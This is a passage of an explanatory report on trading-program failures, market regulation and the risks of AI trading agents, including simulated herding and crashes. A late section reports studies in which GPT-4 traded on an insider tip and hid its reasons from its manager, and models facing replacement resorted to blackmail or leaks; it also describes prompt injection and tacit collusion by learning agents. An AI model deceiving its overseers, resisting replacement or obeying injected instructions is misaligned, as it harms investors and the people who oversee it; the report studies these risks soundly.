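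The rule does not cover futures, and an identical rule for futures would probably have allowed the 2010 sale, because the fund could afford the trade and its program split it into many small orders. The danger came from how fast the program sold in a falling market, which a credit limit does not measure.

### Testing before release

The European Union also regulates how firms build and test their programs. Its technical standard for algorithmic trading firms, RTS 6, has applied since January 2018, and the UK kept it after leaving the EU. Several of its requirements match failures described earlier.

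| What RTS 6 requires of a firm | Failure it answers |
|---|---|
| Test programs in an environment separate from live trading | Faulty code that reaches the market untested |
| Start new programs with caps on their orders, positions and number of exchanges | Faults that appear only in live trading |
| Disable a strategy after a set number of repeated executions, until a named person restarts it | Endless loops, such as Power Peg's |
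| Have a kill switch | Staff trying to repair a program while it trades |
| Generate alerts within five seconds of a problem | Warnings that arrive too late or that nobody reads |
| Show that systems can handle twice the busiest message and trading volumes of the past six months | Systems that slow down or fail in heavy trading |
| Assess all of this once a year | Controls that lapse without anyone noticing |

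The limit on repeated executions is the most direct answer to Knight. The volume test is less demanding than it sounds, because doubling the number of messages shows only whether a firm's computers can keep up, not whether the program should be trading at all. The fund's program in 2010 did keep up. If it had been tested on a recording of the calm days before the crash, with volume doubled, it would have finished in about 70 minutes instead of 140 and passed.

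RTS 6 also requires firms to make sure that their programs work effectively in stressed markets and do not contribute to disorderly trading. It largely lets each firm choose how to check this, but a firm has no good way to do so on its own. Whether its sales are harmless depends on how its competitors' programs respond, and the firm has to guess those responses when it simulates a crash.

A weakness of the yearly self-assessment is that firms review themselves. A firm's risk staff write the report, its internal auditors check it and its senior managers approve it. That is more scrutiny than Knight's 2011 review received, but all of these people may share the same assumptions about what could go wrong. A yearly review can also easily miss a fault that lasts only a few months. Citigroup's London business was subject to the standard in 2021 when its order router ran for four months without several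 of its checks.

In August 2025, the FCA published a review of algorithmic trading controls at a group of principal trading firms. It found improvements since its previous review in 2018, but also weaknesses in some firms' self-assessments and documentation. Because the review compared firms with the regulatory standard, it is useful evidence about compliance but can't show whether a fully compliant firm would behave well in rare market conditions.

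### Rules at the exchange

Every order on an exchange passes through its systems, so the exchange can apply a safeguard to everyone at once. After the flash crash, US regulators and exchanges used such safeguards to address the absurd prices in individual shares and the reasons market makers had given for leaving the market.

The exchanges ended placeholder quotes in December 2010. For most of the day, market makers in most large companies' shares must now bid within 8% of the best bid in the market. If the best bid for a share is $40, a market maker must bid at least $36.80. An investor who sold 100 shares at that bid would receive $3,680, compared with $1 from a one-cent placeholder.

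The duty normally covers only 100 shares, though. If no other bids are left, the market maker can buy 100 shares at $36.80 and then post its next bid 8% lower, at $33.86. Its fifth purchase would be at $26.36, so sales of only 500 shares would have lowered the price by about a third. Price bands prevent this. With the usual 5% band around a price of $40, nobody can trade below $38 until the band moves or trading pauses. Oddly, a market maker can still meet its duty with a bid of $36.80, even though the band stops anyone from selling at that price.

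Regulators also addressed market makers' fear that exchanges would cancel their trades. The exchanges chose the 60% cutoff for the 6 May 2010 crash only after it had happened. Rules that the SEC approved that September set cutoffs in advance. In an event that affects more than 20 securities, for example, the exchanges cancel trades at least 30% away from a reference price. A firm considering buying in a crash could now work out which trades would stand. The new rules reduced the problem but did not end it, and some firms still feared cancellations on 24 August 2015.

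To keep market makers in the market, the EU requires firms that make markets with programs to sign an agreement with the exchange and quote for at least half of the trading day. The agreement lets a firm stop in exceptional circumstances, including extreme volatility that has triggered trading halts in most of the securities in that part of the market. This exception is reasonable because a duty to keep buying in a collapse could bankrupt the firm, but it makes the duty weakest in the conditions that prompted it.

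US regulators also revised the market-wide circuit breaker. The old version stopped trading only if the Dow Jones Industrial Average fell by 10%, which did not happen in the flash crash of 6 May 2010. Under the rules in force since 2013, trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls by 7%, stops again at 13%, and ends for the day at 20%. At its low in the flash crash, the S&P 500 was about 8.6% below the previous day's close, which would have triggered the first halt under the new rules.

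The new breaker stopped trading for the first time on 9 March 2020, and again on 12, 16 and 18 March. A working group of exchanges and other firms concluded in 2021 that the halts had worked as intended, and found no significant sign of a magnet effect. The exchanges were assessing their own safeguard, but the index did not reach the 13% threshold on any of the four days, which supports part of their conclusion. The American breaker leaves 13 percentage points between the first halt and closing for the day, compared with two in China, so investors had much less reason to fear being locked in.

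In 2014, after several serious failures at exchanges, including Nasdaq's mishandling of Facebook's first day of trading, the SEC adopted Regulation SCI (Systems Compliance and Integrity). It requires exchanges, clearing houses and the largest alternative trading platforms to test their systems, maintain backups and report serious faults to the SEC.

The regulation has not ended such faults. On 24 January 2023, the New York Stock Exchange failed to hold opening auctions in about 250 stocks, and many of them opened at erratic prices. The exchange blamed a manual error in configuring its disaster recovery system. Knight's smaller accident in 2011 had also begun with a disaster recovery exercise.

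Regulation SCI would not have applied to Knight, because it does not cover ordinary brokers. The SEC proposed in 2023 to extend it to the largest brokers, then withdrew the proposal in June 2025.

### Central clearing in Treasuries

The main reform after March 2020 was a rule the SEC adopted in December 2023, which will make many more Treasury trades settle through a clearing house. The clearing house becomes the counterparty to both the buyer and the seller. The rule covers most repo lending that involves the clearing house's members, as well as many of the trades that dealers and principal trading firms make through brokers.

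Central clearing addresses the shortage of dealer capacity. Suppose a dealer buys $100 million of bonds from one firm in the morning and sells the same bonds to another firm in the afternoon. If the dealer settles the trades separately, it has $200 million of payments and deliveries to complete, and either firm might fail to pay or deliver. If a clearing house is the counterparty to both trades, they cancel out.

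Michael Fleming and Frank Keane, economists at the New York Fed, estimated in 2021 that clearing all Treasury trades centrally would have cut dealers' daily settlement obligations by about 60% in the weeks around the March 2020 disruption, and by about 70% when trading was heaviest. But central clearing would not have found buyers for the bonds dealers were struggling to resell, because a clearing house can cancel a purchase only against a sale. The clearing requirement also largely excludes ordinary bond sales by mutual funds and foreign central banks.

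Central clearing also changes the borrowing behind the basis trade. Many hedge funds had been able to borrow the full value of their Treasuries in private repo deals, with no haircut. A clearing house collects margin from everyone, which should make it harder to build a very large position on very little capital. But it can also raise its margin when prices swing, which is how the margin spiral starts.

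One remedy is for clearing houses to set margin on the bond and the future together, so that a fund with offsetting positions needs less cash. This can defeat its purpose if funds use the saving to borrow more. The fund in the earlier basis-trade example, with $2.5 million of capital and a combined requirement of 2%, could support a position of at most $125 million. If joint margining halved the requirement, it could support $250 million. If it took the larger position, it would have no more spare cash than before and twice as many bonds that it might have to sell.

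The industry objected mainly to the timetable. Firms needed new contracts, new systems and often a clearing member willing to handle their trades. The original deadlines were 31 December 2025 for purchases and sales and 30 June 2026 for repo. In February 2025, the SEC postponed each by a year, to 31 December 2026 and 30 June 2027, so the requirement has not yet been tested in a crisis.

### Two rules that did not survive

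In November 2015, the CFTC proposed Regulation AT, a set of rules for automated futures trading. Firms that sent their programs' orders directly to an exchange would have had to register, set pre-trade limits, and test and monitor their programs. The proposal resembled RTS 6 in some respects, but it would also have required firms to keep their source code where officials could inspect it.

The source code provision drew the strongest opposition. A trading firm's code may be its most valuable property, and the first version would have let the CFTC and the Department of Justice demand it without a subpoena, the formal legal order they would normally need. Firms also doubted that the government could keep the code safe from hackers. The CFTC revised the proposal in 2016 so that the commission would have to approve each request, but critics still wanted it to require a subpoena. The agency withdrew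 Regulation AT in 2020.

In its place the CFTC adopted three principles for exchanges. An exchange must have rules to prevent and reduce disruptions from electronic trading, put all electronic orders through pre-trade checks, and tell the CFTC promptly about significant disruptions. The CFTC argued that detailed rules would soon be out of date and that exchanges already had good controls. CME's five-second pause in 2010 supports that argument. But an exchange earns fees on trading volume, and it sees only its own market, so it cannot tell whether a firm buying its futures is selling the same amount of shares elsewhere.

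The objection to handing over source code was strong, and few officials would have had the time or skill to find a fault like Power Peg in millions of lines. But the withdrawal also meant that officials lost a chance to use the code to check how trading programs respond to fake orders like Navinder Sarao's. Regulators can still subpoena code, but they need to know which firm to ask and why.

The second rule concerned the principal trading firms that supply much of the liquidity in Treasuries. Dealers in US securities must register with the SEC, hold minimum capital and keep records for inspection. Many principal trading firms did not register as dealers, because the law distinguishes a dealer from someone who merely trades on their own account. In February 2024, the SEC adopted a rule that treated a firm as a dealer if its regular trading had the effect of supplying liquidity to others, for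 example because it routinely quoted on both sides of the market.

Hedge funds and crypto companies sued, arguing that a dealer is someone who does business with customers. A federal court in Texas agreed that the SEC had gone beyond its powers and struck the rule down in November 2024. The SEC dropped its appeal early in 2025.

The rule probably would not have changed much in a crisis. Registered dealers have no duty to quote Treasuries, and in October 2014 the bank-dealers, which were already regulated, at times offered almost nothing for sale. A minimum capital requirement might have helped trading firms hold positions longer, or it might have led some to quote less. Losing the rule more clearly hurt supervision, because it would have given regulators regular access to the records of firms that dominate the order book.

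### How existing rules apply to AI agents

Many of these rules apply to artificial intelligence, although regulators did not write them with it in mind. A broker has to check the size of an order whether a person, a simple sell program or a language model decided on it. Until recently, officials mostly regarded this as sufficient. In October 2025, Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, told a committee of MPs that the Bank saw no systemic risk yet from AI in financial markets, according to Les Commons in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*.

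In January 2026, MPs criticised British regulators for taking a "wait and see" approach to AI. Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, rejected that description in a letter dated 1 April, *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (Breeden, 2026). She pointed to the Bank's 2023 principles for managing banks' models, its regular surveys, and its work with AI firms and academics. She defended rules that apply in the same way to any technology, but promised to keep that policy under review.

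Three months later, Breeden (2026) went further in *Agents of change*, a speech to a European Central Bank conference on 30 June, saying of financial regulation that "our frameworks were not built to contemplate autonomous agents". Breeden thinks that requiring a person to approve everything an agent does is unlikely to be realistic, so firms may need more sophisticated ways of assigning responsibility. Breeden also widens the question for supervisors from whether each firm uses its models well to whether anyone can observe and contain what the models do together.

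The amount of AI trading is still uncertain. Breeden thought trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that a survey published by the Bank and the FCA in October 2026 found agents were already common in British finance.

| How much freedom the agents had | Share of firms that reported using them |
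|---|---|
| Supporting decisions that people controlled | 80% |
| Acting within defined restrictions | 46% |
| Conditional autonomy | 22% |
| Broad autonomy | 2% |

These figures cover every use of agents at the firms that answered the full survey, from customer service to payments, so they don't show how many agents place orders. They do suggest that a rule that covered only fully autonomous agents would miss most of the agents now in use. A restricted agent can still join a wave of selling if its restrictions allow it to sell.

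The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, notes that recent incidents showed how hard it is to control both single agents and groups of interacting agents. According to Business Quarter, the Financial Policy Committee warned that agents could speed up movements of deposits and investments even if each one did what its owner intended. The committee still considered the use of agents in critical financial functions to be limited.

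Earlier that month, Hall had already warned that AI trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity, according to *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026). Collusion is new among these risks. In the crises since 1987, programs harmed one another by accident, and most safeguards against disorder would not detect agents that had learned to keep prices favourable to themselves in a calm market.

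### Controls for many agents at once

Hall had suggested a remedy two years earlier, in the May 2024 speech *Monsters in the deep?* (Hall, 2024), which considered how firms' use of AI models could threaten financial stability. Pound Sterling Live's *Unstoppable in a Crisis* reports the speech's main proposal, that firms should train and test trading agents in artificial markets alongside many other agents. This would fill the largest gap in RTS 6, which requires a firm to test its own programs but does not provide anyone else's to test them against.

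Central banks have begun to build such a market for research. On 4 June 2026, the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) launched a joint project with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank. BIS's *Project Logos* (2026) describes a simulated market in which agents based on large language models manage portfolios. According to a BIS poster on the project, the researchers plan to compare these agents with ones that follow simple rules, look for what makes their trades coincide, and see whether they amplify a shock. They also want to test interventions. Breeden suggests one possibility: building public goals such as market stability into the agents' own goals.

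The project is a proof of concept and does not test the agents that firms use. No supervisor yet requires firms to submit their agents for a joint test. MPs had recommended that the Bank and the FCA run stress tests specific to AI. In the April letter, Breeden agrees that such tests are valuable, but the scenario analysis she describes mostly concerns AI's effects on the economy and asset prices. The work on herding is separate and at an earlier stage.

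In the June speech, Breeden also suggests exploring a market-wide kill switch, which would limit or stop trading if faulty AI models caused a meltdown, but gives no details of how it would work. In September, Andrew Bailey, the Bank's governor, called for an AI kill switch ahead of regulation, according to *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation* (Popowicz, 2026).

A switch for a whole market is much harder to design than one for a single firm. If it stopped everybody, it would be a trading halt, with the same risk of frightening investors into selling early. If it stopped only AI agents, the exchange would have to know which orders came from them. Switching them off in a crash could also leave sellers with almost nobody to trade with, if AI agents ever supplied as much of a market's liquidity as principal trading firms do in Treasury futures.

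European advisers have suggested adapting existing tools instead. A report for the European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors the EU's financial system, calls for stronger circuit breakers and changes to the amounts of capital and cash that financial firms must hold. It also proposes labels to tell investors when a financial product uses AI (ESRB, 2025). Capital and cash reserves help whatever the cause of the selling, so regulators would not need to predict how the agents would fail.

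Other official work still focuses on individual firms. The Financial Stability Board, an international body of regulators and central banks, has drawn up 12 practices for adopting AI responsibly, including management oversight, testing and dealing with incidents. Britain also has powers to supervise technology companies that the financial system depends on, though it had not used them by the time of Breeden's April letter. Those powers deal with the failure or disruption of a service, but a service would still be working normally if thousands of agents used the same model and its output led them all to sell.

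### The unanswered letter in Washington

In the United States, the question has come up first with small investors. Some brokers now let customers connect another company's AI agent to their accounts to trade shares. On 23 June 2026, seven House Democrats, led by Bill Foster and Brad Sherman, sent the SEC 13 questions about this practice. Foster and Sherman (2026) note that brokers' disclosures disclaim any duty to supervise or audit the agents and warn that the agents may behave unexpectedly.

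The letter asks whether a broker has fewer obligations when the customer chooses the agent, and whether the agent's developer should have to register with the SEC. SEC chairman Paul Atkins had said in May that regulated firms remain responsible for the tools they deploy. *Why Is the SEC So Silent About Agentic Trading?* (elmerdata.ai, 2026), a post on a personal blog, points out that this doesn't settle who is responsible when the broker provides the account, another company provides the agent and the customer connects the two. The lawmakers asked for answers by 31 July. The post reports finding no public reply by 13 August, and notes that agencies often answer letters from the minority party late, privately or not at all.

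The letter also asks whether the SEC has studied herding among agents trained on similar data. It encourages the SEC to return to a 2023 proposal, withdrawn in June 2025, on conflicts of interest in brokers' and advisers' use of predictive technology. That proposal was about firms putting their own interests ahead of their customers', so reviving it would do little about herding.

Most of the guardrails that Foster and Sherman list, such as caps on funding, positions and order sizes, would not prevent many agents from selling at once. If 100,000 customers have agents built on the same model, and each agent sells $5,000 of the same share within a few minutes, they sell $500 million in total. Each order would still be too small to trigger a broker's limit.

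## Do AI trading agents repeat these failures?

In simulated markets, trading agents built on language models have repeated these failures by selling together in response to a false headline and by deepening a crash that began elsewhere. There is much less evidence from real markets, partly because the agents are new and partly because an order book does not show who or what placed an order.

### What the agents are and who uses them

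A language model is a program trained on huge amounts of text to write replies to what it reads. A trading agent runs such a model in a loop. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual steps. The agent gathers prices and news, looks up notes on its past trades, reasons about what to do, places an order and stores the result for next time.

Language models have no written equivalent of the 9% rule that drove the 2010 sell program, which anyone with access could read. To learn what a model will do after a 6% fall, a developer has to test it on one several times, because its answer can vary.

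By September 2026, the American broker Robinhood had reported more than 150,000 accounts with trading agents, according to *Trading Agents or Market Crashers* (Wang and Saxena, 2026). It had announced in July that any US customer could let an agent trade options. The number of accounts does not show how much money the agents control or how often they trade.

Looser measures of AI use give much larger figures. In a March 2026 survey of 938 US investors, cited by Kohli, 62% said they used AI tools for investment decisions, but only 22% used them to help with decisions about their portfolios. Meng and Chen cite an industry survey in which about 91% of hedge funds used AI tools or planned to, which could include funds whose analysts used a chatbot to summarise company reports.

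### Safeguards missing from published designs

Wang and Saxena rated 15 academic designs for trading agents on how well they would cope with market stress and with attacks. For market stress, they rated each design on early warning of a crash, fast reaction, limits on losses and recovery afterwards. No design earned full marks on any of the four, and 39 of the 60 ratings were zero.

None of the 15 papers described a way to stop trading without waiting for the language model to answer. TradingAgents, a popular free design in which several models debate each trade, took more than four minutes per decision even in its fastest configuration. No paper described both recording where a news item came from and checking the item against a second source.

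A zero means only that a paper did not describe a safeguard, so Wang and Saxena also examined the released code, which was available for seven designs. None of the seven used anything outside the language model to enforce a limit on losses or positions. QuantAgent's code lacked both the risk-monitoring agent and the stop-loss that its paper described.

These are research prototypes, and none of the released code can send an order to a broker. If a user connected one to a brokerage account, the broker's pre-trade limits would still apply, but they would not stop an agent from selling the few hundred shares it owns.

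### How three models traded the same position

Wang and Saxena showed 108 market snapshots to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash. In each snapshot, the model owned 300 shares of Microsoft, JPMorgan or Exxon. The price had moved by −6% to +6% in five minutes, and the model had either just bought the shares or held them at a 3% loss. Half the snapshots included an unsourced report that US regulators were investigating the company's accounts. Each model responded to every snapshot three times.

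| Model | Sold after the headline | Behaviour without a headline |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 77% of answers | Did not trade |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 100% | Sold in 89% of answers after a 6% fall if it already had a loss |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 100% | Often bought after a fall if it had just invested; sometimes sold if it had a loss |

When the models sold in response to the headline, they sold all or nearly all of the 300 shares. Luna and DeepSeek also sold in most cases when the headline reported a chief executive's resignation or a weaker profit forecast instead of an investigation. All three models sold in response to at least one real hoax from the past.

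Selling on such a report is defensible for one small investor, because the report might be true and the sale barely moves the price. But the rule is misplaced in the same sense as a stop-loss order, since it works only as long as few other people are following it at the same moment.

### Four hundred agents in one market

Wang and Saxena then built a simulated market for a single stock worth $100 a share and filled it with agents that bought and sold as often as the models had in the snapshots. Each agent held 300 shares and made a decision every four minutes, the speed the pair had measured for TradingAgents. The other side of the market was mainly "value traders", who bought 80 shares a second for every dollar the price was below $100.

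That last number makes the results easier to understand. If sellers offer s shares a second, the price should settle where the value traders buy exactly that many, at a discount in dollars of

d = s / 80.

The table compares this rough calculation with the simulation's results.

| Who sells | Shares | Time | Shares per second | Calculated fall | Simulated fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A sell program | 120,000 | 10 minutes | 200 | 2.5% | 2.6% |
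| A larger program, to imitate 2010 | 220,000 | 5 minutes | 733 | 9.2% | 9.2% |
| 400 DeepSeek agents after the headline | About 112,000 | 4 minutes | 467 | 5.8% | 9.6% |

The agents sold slightly fewer shares than the smaller program, but the price fell more than three times as far. Speed accounts for much of the difference, and the rest probably comes from how the agents sold. Each agent sold 300 shares in a single order, so the sales arrived in bursts, and the simulated market became less liquid as prices swung more.

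Wang and Saxena counted a fall of at least 5% as a flash crash. The fake headline caused a flash crash in 2% of runs with 100 DeepSeek agents and in 92% of runs with 200. With 400 agents, the market crashed in every run, whichever of the three models the agents followed. Testing the headline on 100 agents would therefore have given a developer little warning of the crashes that occurred with more agents.

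The agents could also worsen a crash they had not started. In the 2010-style crash, 400 DeepSeek agents deepened the fall from 9.2% to 17.3%, because many of them sold once they were losing money. Gemini agents, some of which bought as prices fell, deepened it to 10.8%. With Luna agents, the fall stayed at 9.2%.

Luna's good result depended on its instructions as well as on the model. In another test, Wang and Saxena added one sentence to each agent's prompt, telling it to act as one of five kinds of investor. Some became momentum traders, who buy what is rising and sell what is falling. With these prompts, the 400 Luna agents deepened the same crash to 12.7%, showing latent behaviour that the original test could not have found.

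### Limits that worked and a stop-loss that backfired

The Limit Up-Limit Down pause that US exchanges use never started in 300 runs with the fake headline and 200 or 400 agents, because the five-minute average that sets its 5% band fell along with the price.

Suppose a share holds at $100 for a minute, then slides steadily to $92 over the next four. Its five-minute average is $96.80, and the lower edge of the band is 5% below that, at about $91.96, so the share has lost 8% without reaching it. In the 2010-style crash, the price fell fast enough to trigger the pause about twice per run, but 400 DeepSeek agents still deepened the fall to 12.9%.

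Safeguards attached to the agents, none of which depended on the language model's judgement, did better. One froze their new orders for ten minutes after an unusually sharp one-minute fall. Another capped each agent's position at 300 shares and stopped it from trading once it had lost 3%. A third filtered out any headline that a second source had not confirmed.

| Safeguard, with 400 DeepSeek agents | Fall after fake headline | Fall with sell program | Fall in 2010-style crash |
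|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.6% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Automatic freeze | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Loss and position limits | 3.6% | 3.3% | 9.2% |
| Second source for news | 0.1% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| No agents in the market | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |

Together, the freeze and the limits prevented the crashes that the agents had caused and kept the agents from deepening other crashes. Checking the news helped only when news was the problem. But the freeze also sometimes stopped the agents in calm markets, on average 0.6 times an hour for 400 DeepSeek agents and 2.4 times for Gemini agents.

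The outcome depended heavily on what happened after an agent reached its loss limit. When Wang and Saxena replaced the 3% limit with a stop-loss that sold the agent's shares, 400 of 450 shocks ended with the price down by more than half. Each round of forced sales pushed more agents past the threshold, as in the margin spiral in Treasuries.

### What the simulation leaves out

The simulated share is thinly traded. Selling about $12 million of it over ten minutes lowers the price by 2.6%, whereas the same sale would barely move the shares of the largest companies. Wang and Saxena found that the number of agents needed for a crash grows roughly in proportion to the market's depth. When they made the market five times deeper, 1,500 agents caused a crash in every run. That is about 1% of Robinhood's agent accounts, but all 1,500 would have to own the same share and react to the same headline.

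They would also have to act at nearly the same time. When Wang and Saxena gave each agent its own decision interval of one to ten minutes, the headline crashed the market in only 13% of runs with 400 agents, but in 97% with 600. Splitting each sale into four orders prevented crashes with 200 agents but not with 400.

Most runs drew each decision from a table of the earlier answers, nine for each market condition, instead of consulting a language model. To check this shortcut, the researchers had Luna make the decisions live in some runs with the fake headline. With 200 agents, the market crashed in nine of ten live runs, the same number as with the table.

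The simulation makes the safeguards look better than they are by assuming that value traders never run out of money, suspect bad data or decide to wait, so someone is always left to buy. On 6 May 2010, many market makers paused at the same time and left shares with no serious bids. If AI agents came to supply much of the buying in a real market, freezing them all after a sharp fall could have the same effect.

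### Whether different models would trade differently

If every agent ran on a different company's model, their mistakes might cancel out. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) tested how alike models are by giving seven of them 64 market scenarios. They removed the part of each model's trading that followed from the gap between the share's price and its true value. They then measured how closely the remaining parts matched, since a close match would suggest shared habits or biases.

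Pairs of models that were more capable on general tests traded more alike. Coming from the same company had no clear effect. Averaging the decisions of more and more models would still leave about half the variance of a single model's decisions, much as the formula for the effective number of traders predicts.

Seven models give only 21 pairs, and each model appears in six of them. The pairs are therefore not independent, so the link with capability is probably less certain than the statistical tests suggest.

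Ross and colleagues also let language models trade in a simulated market alongside traders who bought and sold at random. When the models had accurate information, adding more of them kept prices closer to true value. Then the researchers gave every agent eight comments in each round, all claiming that the stated value was 25% to 30% too high. With only language models trading, the average pricing error rose to between five and seven times its baseline. Every order had moved the price towards true value when the comments were neutral, but only 42% of orders from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so when the comments were false.

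This is good evidence that agents with the same false information can make the same mistake, but weaker support for the paper's title. Each simulated market contained copies of a single model, so the experiment could not test what happens when capable models from different companies become more alike. The false comments also told the agents to use the lower value, so the experiment partly tested how readily they follow instructions in what they read.

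Kohli's simulation seems to support the opposite conclusion, since varying the risk rules reduced market-wide falls but adding model providers did not. The three simulations model and measure different things.

| | Wang and Saxena | Ross and colleagues | Kohli |
|---|---|---|---|
| What decides a trade | Recorded answers of language models | Language models, asked each round | Programmed rules, with shared views based on studies of language models |
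| Market | One share | One share | 20 shares |
| Harm measured | Deepest fall in price | Gap between price and true value | Market-wide falls caused by the agents |
| Effect of mixing models | None after the headline, some in a crash | Not tested in the simulated market | Almost none |

In a market with one share, agents that no longer want it can only sell, whereas Kohli's agents can switch to another share. Kohli's agents move into cash together mainly because of risk rules, which stay the same whichever company supplies the model.

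Real agents may not separate opinions from risk rules so neatly. DeepSeek's habit of selling once it had a loss works like a risk rule, though nobody programmed it as one. When Wang and Saxena mixed the three models, the 2010-style crash deepened to 12.8%, less than the 17.3% with DeepSeek alone, because a third of the agents now followed Luna and did not sell on falling prices. Mixing made no difference after the fake headline, since all three models sold. A supervisor would therefore need to know how models respond to particular events, not just how many companies make them.

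Having more providers limits the damage when one fails. Kohli simulated a false signal that reached only one provider's clients. The market fell by up to 1.05% when that provider served 80% of the agents, and by 0.19% when it served 10%. The 80% case is close to the consumer market, where one company accounted for 80.5% of worldwide chatbot use in September 2026.

Kohli also replayed real crises with AI agents managing 10% of the market. The agents deepened the 2020 fall by about 8.6 percentage points. They made the 2008 low slightly shallower because they sold early in the long decline and bought again before it ended. Ordinary volatility was almost no use as a warning because the agents barely changed it. Over ten simulated years, it was 19.5% without them and 19.7% when they managed 15% of the market.

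Federal Reserve economists Nagaraj and Lee (2026) reach a stricter conclusion in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*. They argue mathematically that adding more agents cannot dilute a risk that comes from a model they all share, and that monitoring cannot remove it. They recommend limiting dependence on any one model in advance. Part of their argument assumes that nobody can stop a harmful action before it becomes irreversible, but a broker often can by blocking the order. Wang and Saxena's safeguards also succeeded while every agent still used the same model.

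### Coordination without an agreement

AI agents could also harm a market while it looks calm. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) simulated speculators that had information about an asset's true value. The speculators were reinforcement learning programs, which tried different actions and repeated those that earned the most. They could not communicate and were not told to cooperate, but they learned to trade less aggressively on their information, which kept their profits above the competitive level.

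The programs learned to hold back from aggressive trading in two ways. In some markets, they learned to punish one another. If the price showed that one of them had traded too aggressively, they all traded aggressively for a while, and the extra profits from holding back disappeared. This made holding back more profitable than trading aggressively. Dou and colleagues found this pattern when random trading was light enough for a program to infer from the price what its rivals had done.

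The other route to weaker competition was a shared flaw in how the programs learned. Suppose that bold trading earns $10 on average and cautious trading earns $6, but a program's first few bold trades happen to do badly and it estimates their value at $2. It switches to cautious trading and seldom tries bold trading again, so it never corrects the estimate. A program that had overestimated bold trading would keep using it and soon correct the error. Errors that favour caution therefore last longer, and when every program makes them, they all compete less.

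*Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) notes that this second form of coordination can persist even where prices are efficient. It also warns more generally that, although markets can produce good prices from foolish traders if their errors are independent, agents that share a model or training data may share errors too.

Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to the word "collusion" because it means a secret agreement, and the trading agents never made one. This is a serious objection for a court deciding whether anyone broke the law. But other investors get worse prices whatever the behaviour is called, and a supervisor looking for messages between firms would find none.

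*How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (Knowledge at Wharton, October 2026) reported newer research by Dou and Goldstein, in which informed AI speculators could coordinate to manipulate investors who buy when prices rise and sell when they fall. In Wang and Saxena's crash, DeepSeek's agents likewise sold as prices fell. If many small investors used such agents, they would be an obvious target for this manipulation.

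### A single agent under pressure

An agent can also break rules when acting alone. In 2023, Jérémy Scheurer, Mikita Balesni and Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, had OpenAI's GPT-4 act as a stock trader at a simulated firm. A manager told it that the firm needed better results, and a colleague passed on a tip about an unannounced merger. GPT-4 had been told that management disapproved of insider trading, but it often traded on the tip anyway and usually hid the real reason when it reported the trade.

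GPT-4 is long out of date, and the researchers designed the scenario to tempt it. But later models have misbehaved in similar tests. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic put 16 models from several companies in simulated offices where they faced replacement or a conflict with their goals. Some resorted to blackmail or leaked confidential documents. That study did not involve trading, and neither experiment shows how often the models that investors use in 2026 would break the rules on a real account.

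Reading an agent's explanations is not a dependable way to check its decisions. Kohli cites a 2025 study by Yan and colleagues, which found that the reasons trading agents give for their decisions do not reliably match the real reasons. A compliance officer who reads a sensible explanation for every trade could therefore still miss one made on a tip.

Outsiders can also mislead an agent by hiding instructions in a web page or document it reads, an attack called prompt injection. Wang and Saxena cite tests in which such attacks succeeded 10.7% of the time against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and 29.6% of the time against Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The tests used general-purpose agents, so the rates for trading agents may differ.

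Options make a small error more expensive. A put option gives its owner the right to sell shares at a fixed price. Wang and Saxena describe a trader who sells a put on 100 shares at $100 each and buys another at $95 as protection, collecting $1 a share overall. The trader can lose at most $400. If an attacker persuades the agent to leave out the protective put, and it still collects $1 a share, the possible loss rises to $9,900. Checking only whether the agent was betting in the right direction would not reveal the error. Wang and Saxena calculated this example and did not attack a real options agent.

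### Evidence from real markets

The crashes involving AI agents described so far all took place on researchers' computers. Wang and Saxena looked for a study measuring how far a compromised language-model agent could move a market where other language-model agents trade, and found none.

Real events are hard to interpret because people and AI agents react to the same news. Meng and Chen cite the ride-hailing company Lyft, whose shares jumped 67% in after-hours trading because of a typing error. Programs may well have bought first, but a person who believed the mistaken figure would have wanted the shares too, so no one can tell from the price alone how much of the buying came from AI.

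Meng and Chen also looked for signs of AI herding in the holdings that 10,957 US investment managers reported from 2013 to 2024. They compared how widely managers' returns differed in crises and in calm periods. Among managers they classed as human-driven, the differences were 1.41 times as large in crises. Among those they classed as AI-driven, the ratio was 1.08, which was not statistically different from no change.

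They take this as a sign that AI-driven managers make the same errors in calm and in crisis. The ratio would look the same if those managers had held varied portfolios throughout, because it measures only whether the differences changed, not how large they were to begin with. The managers report holdings once a quarter, so a crash that began and ended within an afternoon would barely show up in the data. Most of the data also come from years before language models could trade.

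## Finding rare failures before deployment

An agent that makes 100,000 decisions a day can pass 1,000 tests without a mistake and still fail 300 times a day. The figure comes from the rule of three, which medical statisticians use for side effects that nobody in a trial has suffered. If an agent fails at a rate p and the tests are independent, the chance of n clean tests in a row is (1 − p)^n. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives approximately

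p = 3/n.

If the true failure rate were higher than 3/n, a clean run of n tests would happen less than one time in 20.

| Clean tests | Highest failure rate at 95% confidence | Failures a day in 100,000 decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 3,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 300 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 30 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 1 |

*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends the rule for samples of more than 30. It also recommends checking how thoroughly investigators looked for side effects in a trial. Tests of agents need the same check, because testers will record a failure as a clean result if their test cannot detect it.

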